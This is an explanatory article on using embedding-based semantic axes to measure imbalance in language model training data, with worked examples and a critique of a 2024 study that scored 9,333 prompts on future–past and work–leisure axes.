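# Measuring imbalance in language model training data with embedding-based semantic axes

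## What does it mean to say that training data leans one way?

A semantic axis is a tool for estimating whether a body of text contains more about one subject than about its opposite, such as the future and the past, or work and leisure. The method turns each document into a list of numbers, compares that list with a direction running between two opposed phrases, and counts how many documents fall on each side. Researchers apply it to the text that language models learn from. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from examples, so people who build or study these models want to know what the examples contain. In *Towards Transparency*, de Dampierre, Mogoutov and Baumard (2024) applied the method to 9,333 prompts, the requests that users type to a chatbot, and reported the results as percentages. The meaning of such a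 percentage depends first on the kind of text analyzed.

### Kinds of training data

The texts a language model learns from make up its training corpus. Developers of chatbots use several kinds of text, at different stages.

Pretraining text comes first and is by far the largest part. It consists of ordinary documents, mostly web pages, and the model learns from them by predicting each next token (a word or a fragment of one). The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the pretraining data behind its Olmo models, which is rare. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents. About 76% of the tokens come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and most of the rest from scientific PDFs and program code. A model with only this training is called a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that base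 models complete text and do not follow instructions, so a question typed into one may well produce a list of further questions.

Instruction data teaches a model to respond by pairing prompts with answers for it to imitate. Olmo 3's developers used 2,152,112 prompts for this stage of their chat model. Each item of preference data contains a prompt and two answers, one marked as better, and training pushes the model towards the better one. Olmo 3's preference set draws on 259,922 prompts. For many of these items, the developers took the better answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the worse one from a model with 0.6 billion, so the word "preference" can mislead because no person judged the answers.

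Pretraining and instruction training overlap somewhat. Between the two, the Olmo team ran a further stage on 100 billion tokens, about 6 billion of which were instruction data.

A single model's training data can lean differently at different stages of training. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to label documents from Olmo 3's data as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in the pretraining text, 6.28 to 1 in the instruction data and 4.46 to 1 in the preference data. Documents with any political leaning were more common in the pretraining text (6.0%) than in the instruction data (2.6%) or the preference data (2.3%). In validation tests, the labelling models missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones,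 so the exact ratios are uncertain, but this error is unlikely to explain differences this large. Measuring only the instruction data and assuming the rest was the same would overstate the pretraining ratio more than threefold.

Prompts without answers are even narrower evidence. A request for next week's meal plan concerns the future, but the model learns to imitate the answer during instruction training. A lean among prompts therefore mainly reflects what people ask for.

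### Sentence embeddings and cosine similarity

To compare texts by meaning, a computer needs them as numbers. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a sentence or document into a fixed-length list of numbers, usually several hundred or more, called a sentence embedding. Developers typically train the network on pairs of sentences of known similarity, adjusting it until texts with similar meanings get similar lists. No single number in a list has a readable meaning, so the information comes from comparing one list with another.

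The usual comparison is cosine similarity. Picture each list as an arrow from a common starting point. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For embeddings a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

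Suppose an invented model with only two numbers per text gives these embeddings:

- "The train leaves at nine": (4, 3)
- "Departure is at 9 a.m.": (3, 4)
- "She fried two eggs": (−3, 4)

Each arrow has length 5. The pair of sentences about the train scores (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. The pair made up of "The train leaves at nine" and the sentence about eggs scores (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0. Doubling an embedding, for example from (4, 3) to (8, 6), doesn't change its scores, because its length cancels out and only its direction matters.

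But "Departure is at 9 a.m." and the eggs score (−9 + 16) / 25 = 0.28, though they are no more related than the other unrelated pair. Real embedding models behave like this too, so a score of 0.28 has no fixed meaning on its own. De Dampierre and colleagues note that a similarity score makes sense to people only above some threshold, which differs from model to model.

Two texts can have similar embeddings because they share a subject or because they are written in a similar way. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 clusters of nearby embeddings, then compared the clusters with separate labels for each page's topic and format (tutorial, academic writing and so on). On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, the clusters matched topic at 0.46 and format at 0.13. Closeness in that embedding model therefore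 reflects subject more than manner of writing, which suits a measure of subject matter but is less promising for a measure of tone or attitude.

### Four things called bias

People who call a training corpus biased can mean different things. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni et al., 2025) lists sixteen types of data bias and describes the list as incomplete. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology, found that their motivations were often vague and inconsistent. Four meanings matter for reading a semantic axis: unequal amounts of text about two subjects, unequal association between subjects, unfavourable portrayal, and skewed behaviour of the trained model.

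An invented corpus keeps them apart. It has 100 short documents, each about one person, who is a woman or a man and is either at work or at leisure. After training, someone tests whether the model writes "he" and "she" equally often for an engineer. Four versions of this corpus each have one kind of bias and no other:

| Where the skew lies | Women at work | Women at leisure | Men at work | Men at leisure | Documents that mock their subject | Model's pronouns for engineers |
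|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 | none | equal |
| Association | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | none | equal |
| Portrayal | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 20, all about women | equal |
| Model behaviour | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | none | mostly "he" |

The case in the last column can arise in practice, because developers usually train a model further on other data, which can remove a skew or introduce one.

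**Amount.** Suppose a dataset has 80 documents about men and 20 about women, and half of each group's documents show them at work. The dataset has a representational imbalance, which means unequal amounts of text about two opposed subjects or groups, judged against a stated reference such as equal numbers or the make-up of a population. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) measured this imbalance in four Spanish datasets by counting nouns and pronouns for people, and found four to six masculine words for every feminine one. In English translations of the same texts, the ratio was between 1:1 and 3.5:1. Spanish traditionally uses the masculine plural for mixed groups, and the researchers chose to count those plurals as male, so even a simple count depends on a decision about what to count. The paper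 also defines representation bias to include stereotyping and limited portrayal, which a word count can't detect.

**Association.** Women and men now have 50 documents each, and so do work and leisure. Neither count alone shows anything. The skew appears only in the combination, since 40 of the 50 documents about women concern leisure, against 10 of the 50 about men. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, express this kind of link for a word w as

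δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he").

PMI, pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. In the invented corpus, where we count documents instead of words, leisure and women occur together in 0.40 of the documents. Chance predicts 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the ratio is 1.6. For leisure and men the ratio is 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4. The difference between the logarithms, δ, is log 4, about 1.39. In the version with only 20 documents about women, both ratios equal 1 and δ is zero. δ therefore depends only on what each group appears with, regardless of how much text the group has.

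An association can do harm even when no sentence in the data is unkind. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) gives the example of "attractive", which is a compliment but can still harm women if it weakens their association with "professional".

**Portrayal.** All four groups have 25 documents, but 20 of the 25 about women mock them. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) studied amount and portrayal separately for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. An automatic classifier found it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents, depending on the pretraining corpus. Human readers then judged a sample from C4, a widely used web corpus, and the paper concluded that more than a quarter of these texts may be inappropriate for a model to reproduce. The readers were all native speakers, but they hardly agreed with one another.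 On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, they scored 0.19 on whether a text was appropriate and −0.02 on whether it was stereotyped. The estimate of a quarter is therefore uncertain, and portrayal looks much harder to measure than amount, with or without embeddings.

**Model behaviour.** In this case, the trained model leans one way even though the corpus is even on every count. Belem and colleagues gave 28 language models pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here", and otherwise contain no words strongly linked to either gender. A pair counted as neutral if the model's probabilities for the two versions differed by less than a factor of 1.65. The models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of pairs, so a model can favour one gender even when the other words in a sentence have no strong link to either.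 The training data could still be the cause, since a corpus with more "he" than "she" overall could produce the same preference. How much a lean in the data affects a model has to be measured separately.

A perfectly accurate work–leisure measurement would give 50% work and 50% leisure for all four versions. A woman–man measurement would show an imbalance only in the version with unequal amounts. Detecting the association requires cross-tabulating the two measurements, and even that can't detect the mockery or the model's habit with engineers. A percentage from a single axis is at best evidence about amounts.

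### Why anyone wants a quick measurement

A full pretraining corpus is too large for people to read. At one document a minute, one person would need about 32,000 working years to read Olmo 3's pretraining text and about 18 to read its instruction prompts. Ceron and colleagues used language models to do the reading, but still had to work from samples of at most half a million documents per dataset because the full sets would have taken too much computing. Small collections are more manageable. At the same rate, one person could read 9,333 prompts in about four weeks, so a set of that size is also a good place to check a fast method against human readers.

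Source labels don't show which way a corpus leans. De Dampierre and colleagues object that categories such as "books", "social media" and "webpages" are too broad and that people choose them before looking at the content. The Pile, an older open corpus, is about 15% books and 18% web pages, but these shares don't show whether it has more text about the past or the future. Newer corpora often lack even this structure because, as Wettig and colleagues point out, they come from Common Crawl alone, with no summary of their contents. Individual websites are too narrow a category, since the 200-billion-token corpus spans more than 14 million of them.

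Wettig and colleagues trained classifiers that assign each page to one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, and the Olmo team adopted the topic labels. A fixed set of labels covers the distinctions its designers foresaw, and this one includes history but not the future. With a semantic axis, a researcher can measure a new distinction in the same corpus by writing two new phrases.

Developers seldom describe the contents of their training data adequately. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the published documents for 41 language model releases against a fixed list of disclosure criteria. Developers adequately described the size of the pretraining data for 37 releases, but its subject areas for only three and its languages for only two. If a developer withholds the text itself, no measurement method helps, including a semantic axis.

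When the training text is available, this method is appealing because it needs only two phrases and one embedding per document to produce a percentage for the whole corpus. That percentage may partly reflect the documents and partly the choice of phrases, the embedding model or the cutoff between the two sides. Even a sound figure would not show whether the lean is large by any sensible comparison, or whether it affects the model.

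## How is an axis built, and how does a document get its score?

A semantic axis is built from two opposed words or sentences, called poles. De Dampierre and colleagues, for example, built their time axis from the sentences "this is about the future" and "this is about the past". An embedding model embeds both poles, and subtracting the second embedding from the first gives the axis, a direction that runs from the second pole towards the first. The same model then embeds every document. A document's axis score is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the axis. A positive score puts the document on the side of the first pole, and a negative score on the side of the second.

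### From rating scales to sentence embeddings

In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood asked people to rate words on seven-step scales between opposed adjectives, such as sweet and sour or rugged and delicate. He called the technique the semantic differential. Three factors accounted for most of the variation in the ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). The technique was slow because every new word and every new scale needed more raters.

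Turney and Littman (2003), in *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, kept the evaluative scale but replaced the raters with statistics about which words occur near each other. They chose seven positive words, including "good", "nice" and "excellent", and seven negative words, including "bad", "nasty" and "poor". A word's score was the sum of its associations with the positive words minus the sum of its associations with the negative words. They measured association with pointwise mutual information, estimated from the number of web pages on which a search engine found the two words within ten words of each other. The sign of the score matched a hand-assigned label for 82.8% of 3,596 words, and for 95.5% of the half with the strongest scores. Scores closer to zero were therefore much more likely to have the wrong sign, which matters for any method that counts positive and negative scores but ignores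 their size.

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, compared their method with Osgood's but used word embeddings, in which each word has a list of numbers and words from similar contexts have similar lists. In such a model, "man" minus "woman" points in roughly the same direction as "he" minus "she". Kozlowski and colleagues averaged several of these differences into a gender axis and computed its cosine similarity with the names of sports. Softball and tennis fell on the feminine side and boxing and hockey on the masculine side, while soccer lay almost at a right angle to the axis. Once the embeddings exist, a new scale requires only a few more word pairs.

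*SemAxis* (An, Kwak and Ahn, 2018) built 732 axes from pairs of opposites in ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts, keeping only pairs that a majority of crowdworkers confirmed as opposites. The axes overlapped little, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.062 between pairs of axes. The method can also add the words with the nearest embeddings to each pole, so that an axis depends less on two particular words. An and colleagues tested the method on sentiment, with ten hand-picked words at each pole. A randomly chosen positive word outscored a randomly chosen negative one about 92% of the time, against 91% for the best of three more complicated methods. They argued that other axes should work as well because the construction is the same. That is plausible for common opposites, but the test covered only sentiment, for which labelled words already existed.

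Sentence embeddings later allowed researchers to use whole sentences as poles. In *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection*, Luongo, Marocco and Milano (2026) used clinical questionnaire items such as "I felt happy" at one end and "I felt depressed" at the other. A sentence can make clear which sense of a word the researcher means. For example, "this is about the past" naturally refers to time, while the word "past" alone could also have the sense it has in "she drove past the house".

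### Combining several poles

An axis from a single pair depends heavily on the choice of that pair, so many researchers use several phrases for each pole. Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the embeddings of n phrases for one side, b₁, b₂ and so on those of m phrases for the other, and d the embedding of a document. Researchers have combined them in three main ways:

- Difference of similarities: score = Σ cos(d, aᵢ) − Σ cos(d, bⱼ)
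- Difference of pole averages: axis = (1/n) Σ aᵢ − (1/m) Σ bⱼ
- Average of pair differences: axis = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

Turney and Littman used the difference of similarities, measuring association with cosine in one version of their method. An and colleagues subtracted one pole's average from the other's, as did Luongo and colleagues. Kozlowski and colleagues averaged the differences within pairs.

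If each phrase belongs to exactly one pair, subtracting and then averaging gives the same axis as averaging and then subtracting. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) point out this equivalence in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* and write the axis score as a difference of summed similarities, divided by the length of the axis. For embeddings of length 1, all three methods therefore rank documents in the same order and put each one on the same side.

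These methods give different scores when the two poles have unequal numbers of phrases. Suppose a researcher writes four phrases about the future and two about the past, and a document has a similarity of 0.5 to all six. Subtracting the summed similarities gives 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, a lean towards the future that comes entirely from the extra phrases. Averaging each pole first gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Pair differences require equal numbers of phrases. *A Tool Kit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis* (Stoltz, Taylor and Dudley, 2024) describes another option, principal component analysis, which extracts the main direction of variation among the pair differences. It can also show that no single direction summarizes the pairs well.

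Using several phrases helps if their irrelevant differences cancel out. *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (2025), which builds an axis from positive and negative example sentences, explicitly assumes that everything unrelated to sentiment behaves like random noise and averages to zero. The assumption fails when the irrelevant differences are consistent across the examples. If every example about the future mentions technology and every example about the past mentions war, an average over a hundred pairs will still contain the contrast between technology and war.

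Feuerstein and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they built an axis for time. They used whole texts as poles, pairing early and late State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, and ranked the speeches by axis score. With three pairs and one of their embedding models, the ranking's agreement with the true dates was 0.79, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order. In a second test, on news from 2020 to 2025, an axis built from one period did not reliably order dates outside it. An axis includes every consistent difference between its poles, not just the intended one, and they concluded that theirs reflected the changing events and topics of the period rather than time in general.

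### From two similarities to one score

The formula for the axis score hides a simple comparison. Take one pair of poles, a and b, and suppose that all embeddings have length 1. The dot product of d with a − b is d · a minus d · b, and for embeddings of length 1 each of these dot products equals a cosine. So

cos(d, a − b) = (cos(d, a) − cos(d, b)) / ‖a − b‖.

The length of the axis depends only on how similar the poles are to each other:

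‖a − b‖² = a · a − 2(a · b) + b · b = 2 − 2 cos(a, b).

Putting the two together gives

cos(d, a − b) = (cos(d, a) − cos(d, b)) / √(2 − 2 cos(a, b)).

The top of the fraction shows which pole the document is closer to, and by how much. The bottom is the same positive number for every document, so it never changes a document's side or its rank. It does change the size of the score. When the poles are nearly identical, the bottom is close to zero and a tiny difference in similarity turns into a much larger score:

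| Similarity between the poles | Length of the axis | Score when a document is 0.02 closer to one pole |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

"This is about the future" and "this is about the past" share four of their five words and both concern time, so their embeddings are probably very similar. Subtracting one from the other removes what they share, as intended, but the remainder is small and includes any differences unrelated to time. If the model places "future" closer to business writing than it places "past", a business document can score towards the future without mentioning time.

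In a made-up example, a model represents each text with three numbers, the third of which stands for subjects unrelated to either pole. The poles are a = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and their similarity is 0.96. The axis is a − b = (0.2, −0.2, 0), which has a length of about 0.28.

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to a | Similarity to b | Axis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans strongly towards a | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
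| The first pole itself | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| About something else | (0.1, 0, 0.995) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| About both poles equally | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| About neither pole | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unrelated text has almost no similarity to either pole, but it still scores 0.07, on a's side. That is half the score of the pole sentence itself, which is only 0.14 because the two poles share most of their content and the subtraction removes it. A small score can therefore belong to a text directly about the subject or to an unrelated one.

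The offset is the axis score of a text with no bearing on either pole. The formula does not guarantee that it is zero. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so a score is almost never exactly zero, and a cutoff at zero assigns practically every document to a side. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 documents have no bearing on either pole but score on a's side because of the offset, and the other 1,000 lean towards b. The share on a's side, meaning the percentage of documents whose scores fall on that side of the cutoff, would be 90%, although no document concerns a.

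A score of zero is also ambiguous. Stoltz and colleagues describe it as equal distance from both poles, which fits a text that discusses both at length and a text that discusses neither. In the example, the first text has a similarity of 0.99 to each pole and the second has a similarity of 0 to each, but both score zero because the axis score keeps only the difference between the two similarities.

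The derivation also assumes that embeddings have length 1. Many programs rescale them to this length, but the formula that de Dampierre and colleagues give does not include this step. Without it, the pole with the longer embedding has more influence on the score. Two sentences that differ in one word probably have embeddings of similar length, but even a small difference can matter because a document's similarities to them are also close. If those similarities are 0.60 to a and 0.62 to b, and a is 4% longer than b, the document falls on a's side of the axis even though it is more similar to b. Rescaling both poles to length 1 before subtracting them prevents this.

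### How FrameAxis separates direction from strength

*FrameAxis* (Kwak, An and colleagues, 2020), which de Dampierre and colleagues cite as a model, extended the method from single words to texts. Its purpose was to study framing, the practice of emphasizing one aspect of an issue over others. For instance, a news outlet can cover immigration mainly as a matter of crime without making any false or openly biased claim.

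Kwak and colleagues first took 1,828 pairs of opposed adjectives from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They dropped 207 pairs because their set of word embeddings did not cover them, which left 1,621 axes. For each axis they computed the cosine similarity between the axis and every word w in a text. Call this the word's contribution, c(w). If n(w) is the number of times the word occurs, the text's bias on the axis is

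B = Σ n(w) c(w) / Σ n(w),

which is the average contribution, with frequent words counting for more. "Bias" here means only a lean towards one pole.

The second measure, intensity, describes how much the text uses the axis at all, in either direction:

I = Σ n(w) (c(w) − B₀)² / Σ n(w).

B₀ is the bias of the whole collection from which the text comes. Squaring the distance from B₀ makes every value positive, so words near the two poles can't cancel each other out. Three invented texts of ten words each show the effect on an axis from sad to happy, in a collection where B₀ is zero:

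| Text | Contributions of its words | Bias | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story full of joy and grief | five at 0.4, five at −0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Instructions for a dishwasher | ten at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A cheerful birthday card | ten at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

It takes both bias and intensity to distinguish the three texts, because the story has a similar bias to the dishwasher instructions and a similar intensity to the birthday card.

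Kwak and colleagues then tested whether a text's values could have arisen by chance. For the positive reviews of restaurant service, for example, they drew 1,000 random samples of the same size from the whole collection of reviews and computed the bias and intensity of each. These samples formed the null model, which shows the values to expect from reviews chosen at random. They counted a real value as significant at the 5% level if it fell far enough into either tail of the sampled values. The effect size was the real value minus the average of the sampled values.

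Testing 1,621 axes at that level would produce about 81 significant results even for a random set of reviews. Significance alone is weak evidence for any one axis, so it was sensible of Kwak and colleagues to then rank the significant axes by effect size. The axes with the highest intensity fitted their subjects well: hospitable–inhospitable for service, cheap–expensive for price, savory–unsavory for food and loud–soft for ambience. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the selected axes to random ones.

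The null model requires a background corpus, a body of text to sample from and compare against. For a set of restaurant reviews about service, the obvious background is the rest of the reviews. A training corpus studied on its own has no such background, so a researcher must find one elsewhere before using the test. The axis score in the method of de Dampierre and colleagues corresponds roughly to bias, and their method has no counterpart to intensity.

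### Scoring words or whole documents

FrameAxis adds up the contributions of separate words, so a researcher can see which words produced a result. "Delicious" made up 1.23% of the words in positive reviews of food and 0.10% in the remaining reviews, and this difference explained much of the lean towards "savory". A researcher can also find errors this way. In the embeddings that Kwak and colleagues used, the word "food" had a similarity of 0.43 to "savory" and only 0.16 to "unsavory", although "food" expresses no opinion about taste. The word occurs constantly in reviews of food and would have pushed both good and bad reviews towards "savory", so Kwak and colleagues removed it before computing the scores.

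Adding up words ignores their order, so "not cheap" counts towards "cheap". Turney and Littman found a similar problem when they averaged word scores over sentences from bank reviews. Five of six sentences scored on the correct side. The sixth sarcastically compared the bank to a stranger's warm, sweaty hands in the customer's pockets, and it scored positive because "warm" outweighed the other words.

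A document's score on an axis can be far from its writer's position. When Kwak and colleagues scored news headlines on an axis from legal to illegal, the headline closest to "illegal" was "U.S. to Stop Deporting Some Illegal Immigrants", which reports a more lenient policy. The headline closest to "legal" defended President Trump's immigration order as lawful. Both scores reflect only which words appear in the headlines.

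*Integrating Semantic Directions with Concept Mover's Distance to Measure Binary Concept Engagement* (Taylor and Stoltz, 2020) starts from a different representation of a document, a cloud of word embeddings, and measures how far the cloud must move to reach a concept such as "death". The shorter the distance, the more the document engages with the concept. But opposites occur in similar contexts and have similar embeddings, so a text close to "death" is usually also close to "life". In a worked example from the guide to text2map, a text analysis package, the Shakespeare plays that engage more with one of these words also tend to engage more with the other.

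Measuring the distance to each pole separately is therefore a poor way to tell which one dominates. Taylor and Stoltz replaced the single concept with an axis built from pairs of opposites. In the text2map example, the pairs include death and life, casualty and survivor, and dying and living. The document's score is how far its words must move to reach a point representing the direction from life to death.

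The arithmetic behind the mover's distance is nearly the same as for FrameAxis bias. Stoltz and colleagues describe the mover's distance as each word's share of the document multiplied by how far the word travels, added up over all words. If every word travels to the same point and each word's travel distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, the total equals 1 minus the FrameAxis bias, so both measures put documents in the same order. The mover's distance can therefore also give the same score to a play with equal amounts of life and death and a play with little of either.

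A sentence-embedding model avoids some problems of word counts because it processes the words together. Its embedding of "not cheap" can differ from its embedding of "cheap", though how well a model captures such distinctions needs testing. But each document has only one embedding and one score, so the researcher can no longer list the words that produced the lean, remove a word like "food" from the sum, or compute intensity from the spread of contributions.

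Long documents bring a further loss, which Luongo and colleagues measured. They took an existing dataset in which 145 people had described their mood over the previous two weeks, and scored the answers on axes from low to high depression. For paragraph-length answers, they compared embedding the whole text at once with scoring each sentence separately and averaging the scores. They then correlated each set of scores with the participants' results on a depression questionnaire, correcting for the questionnaire's unreliability. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

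| Poles of the axis | One embedding for the whole text | Average of sentence scores |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire sentences | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Single words | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The questionnaire sentences and the results came from the same questionnaire, which could make the first row look better than it should. But the gap between the procedures was almost as large with a second depression questionnaire (0.59 against 0.76). Scoring sentence by sentence also gave more consistent scores across two halves of the same answer.

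Luongo and colleagues scored each embedding by projection, which is the dot product of the embedding and the axis, divided by the axis's length. With this method, averaging the sentence embeddings and then scoring the average gives exactly the same result as averaging the sentence scores, so the averaging itself can't explain the improvement. The loss must occur when the model compresses a paragraph into a single embedding. Very long texts can lose material even earlier, because embedding models accept a limited number of tokens. Feuerstein and colleagues cut their speeches off at that limit, so anything after it had no effect on the score.

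Luongo and colleagues ran a small study on descriptions of mood, so the size of the loss may differ for other texts and axes. A one-sentence prompt gives the model little to compress, but documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix average about 1,500 tokens, long enough for a page to discuss last year's results in one paragraph and next year's plans in another. Scoring such pages sentence by sentence would separate the two but require many times as many embeddings.

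## What did the study of 9,333 prompts find?

In a June 2024 preprint, De Dampierre and colleagues reported that 85.8% of the prompts leaned towards the future and 76.8% towards work. The preprint introduces Bunka, a software package for exploring collections of text, and presents the semantic axes as the last of its three demonstrations.

### The software and the prompts

Bunka takes a list of texts, embeds them, groups texts with nearby embeddings into topics and draws the result as a two-dimensional map. In the first demonstration, de Dampierre and colleagues sorted the prompts into 15 topics, including web development, mathematics and creative expression. They repeated the grouping with four other embedding models and compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more overlap than chance. The two highest-ranked models scored 0.42. A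 score that far below 1 means that many prompts were grouped differently when the embedding model changed, though the researchers call the topics similar. They used only one embedding model for the axes.

The second demonstration used topics to select training data. De Dampierre and colleagues kept about a sixth of 12,000 items of preference data, choosing those whose preferred answers covered topics missing from the rejected answers. A model trained on this subset scored higher than one trained on the full set on six benchmarks and lower on a seventh, a set of school mathematics problems. They did not train a model on the 9,333 prompts, so the results for the axes describe the data, not a model's behaviour.

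The prompts come from prompt-collective, which De Dampierre and colleagues describe as a community-generated dataset for fine-tuning, the further training of a model after pretraining. The name matches a project announced by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, in which more than 300 contributors produced over 10,000 quality ratings of prompts in under two weeks. People wrote some of those prompts and language models generated others. The two datasets are probably the same. If so, the lean towards work and the future partly reflects what language models write when asked to invent prompts.

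These are short fine-tuning prompts, so the percentages can't show whether pretraining text, such as web pages and books, leans towards the future.

### Two axes and four quadrants

De Dampierre and colleagues embedded the prompts with UAE-Large-V1, one of the top models with fewer than 350 million parameters on a public ranking of embedding models. They built the time axis from sentences about the future and the past, and a second axis from "this is about the work" and "this is about the leisure". A fluent speaker would leave out "the" in both of these sentences, and its effect on the scores is unknown.

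The study describes its choice of the two axes as arbitrary. The axes therefore show what the software can do, and don't address a concern that anyone had raised about these prompts.

Each prompt has a score on both axes, so it is a point on a plot with time in one direction and work–leisure in the other. Bunkatopics' *Getting Started* guide calls this plot a Bourdieu map, after the French sociologist who placed items on two-dimensional maps. The signs of the two scores put each prompt in one of four quadrants, and de Dampierre and colleagues counted the prompts in each. They stated the shares for two quadrants, work and future (69.2%) and leisure and past (6.6%). Subtraction gives the other two:

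| | Future | Past | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 69.2% | 7.6% | 76.8% |
| Leisure | 16.6% | 6.6% | 23.2% |
| Total | 85.8% | 14.2% | 100% |

The paper gives 13.2% for leisure, which looks like a misprint for 23.2%. With a cutoff at zero, every prompt should fall under either work or leisure, but 76.8% and 13.2% add up to only 90%. For 13.2% to be right, the remaining tenth of the prompts, about 930, would need a work–leisure score of exactly zero, which is very unlikely because exact zeros are so rare. Those prompts would also all have to lean towards the future, because the 7.6% for work and past and the 6.6% for leisure and past already add up to the 14.2% reported for the past. With 23.2%, the whole table is consistent.

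De Dampierre and colleagues also grouped the plotted prompts into five clusters and named each after its most distinctive nouns. A cluster on the side of leisure and the future has the nouns "travel", "trip", "activities" and "beach", which makes sense because people ask for help with trips they haven't taken yet. One of the clusters for work and the future is about jobs, employees and teams, and another has the nouns "language", "training", "cloud" and "processing". This last cluster fits less well because questions about cloud computing aren't usually about the future, although an embedding model could plausibly place new technology close to the word "future". If many such prompts scored on the future side, the 85.8% would partly measure how much the prompts concern technology.

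### How closely work and the future are linked

De Dampierre and colleagues conclude from the quadrants that work and the future (69.2%) are more related than leisure and the past (6.6%). But a quadrant can be large simply because both of its sides are common. If a prompt's position on one axis had no bearing on its position on the other, the expected share for work and future would be the product of the two totals:

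0.858 × 0.768 = 0.659, or 65.9%.

The reported share for work and the future together is only 3.3 percentage points higher than chance predicts, or 1.05 times the predicted share. For leisure and the past, chance predicts 0.142 × 0.232 = 0.033, or 3.3%, and the reported share is 2.0 times that. Pointwise mutual information, which measures association using the ratio of the reported share to the predicted one, would therefore rank the two pairs in the opposite order from the paper.

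The scores still differ between the two sides. About 81% of the prompts on the future side lean towards work, compared with 54% on the past side. The correlation between the two sides is about 0.22, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. In a set of 9,333 prompts, random variation would almost never produce a correlation of that size.

The link may come from the axes rather than the prompts. If the embedding model places "work" slightly closer to "future" than to "past", the two axes point partly in the same direction, and a text that scores higher on one will tend to score higher on the other, whatever its subject. De Dampierre and colleagues don't report the angle between their axes, but anyone could compute it from the four pole sentences alone.

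### The radius filter

The published map has an empty circle in the middle. De Dampierre and colleagues regard results near the centre as the most uncertain, because a prompt there is not clearly about work, leisure, the future or the past. They remove these prompts with a radius filter, which works in three steps:

1. Find the highest score on either axis.
2. Multiply it by a coefficient between 0 and 1 to get a radius.
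3. Draw a circle with that radius around the point where both scores are zero, and drop every prompt inside it.

Suppose the highest score is 0.30 and the coefficient is 0.25, so the radius is 0.075. A prompt that scores 0.04 on the time axis and 0.03 on the work–leisure axis is √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05 from the centre, so the filter drops it. A prompt that scores 0.002 on time and 0.10 on work–leisure is about 0.10 from the centre, so it stays and counts towards the future despite its near-zero time score. The filter therefore removes prompts that are weak on both axes, but keeps a prompt with a strong score on one axis even if its side on the other is nearly random.

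The circle also works as a filter only if uninformative prompts score near zero. If the offset is large, prompts unrelated to either pole lie some distance from the centre and may not be filtered out.

The radius depends on a single extreme prompt, so one unusually high score enlarges the circle for all the others. The source code in Bunkatopics' *Bourdieu API* differs from the paper's description by using only the horizontal axis. It also uses the highest score rather than the one furthest from zero, so swapping the left and right poles can change which texts remain. For example, if the horizontal scores run from −0.10 to 0.30, a coefficient of 0.25 gives a radius of 0.075. After a swap, the scores run from −0.30 to 0.10, and the radius shrinks to 0.025. The study may have used a different version of the code, but a re-run with the published package could drop different prompts than the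 paper's formula would.

After filtering, a percentage describes only the prompts outside the circle. Suppose 600 of 1,000 prompts lie inside the circle, split evenly between the future and past sides, and 340 of the 400 outside are on the future side. The future side then has 85% of the prompts after filtering, compared with 64% of all 1,000.

| Question | Calculation | Future share |
|---|---|---|
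| What share of the remaining prompts lean towards the future? | 340 / 400 | 85% |
| What share of all prompts lean towards the future? | (300 + 340) / 1,000 | 64% |
| What share of all prompts lean towards the future and lie outside the circle? | 340 / 1,000 | 34% |

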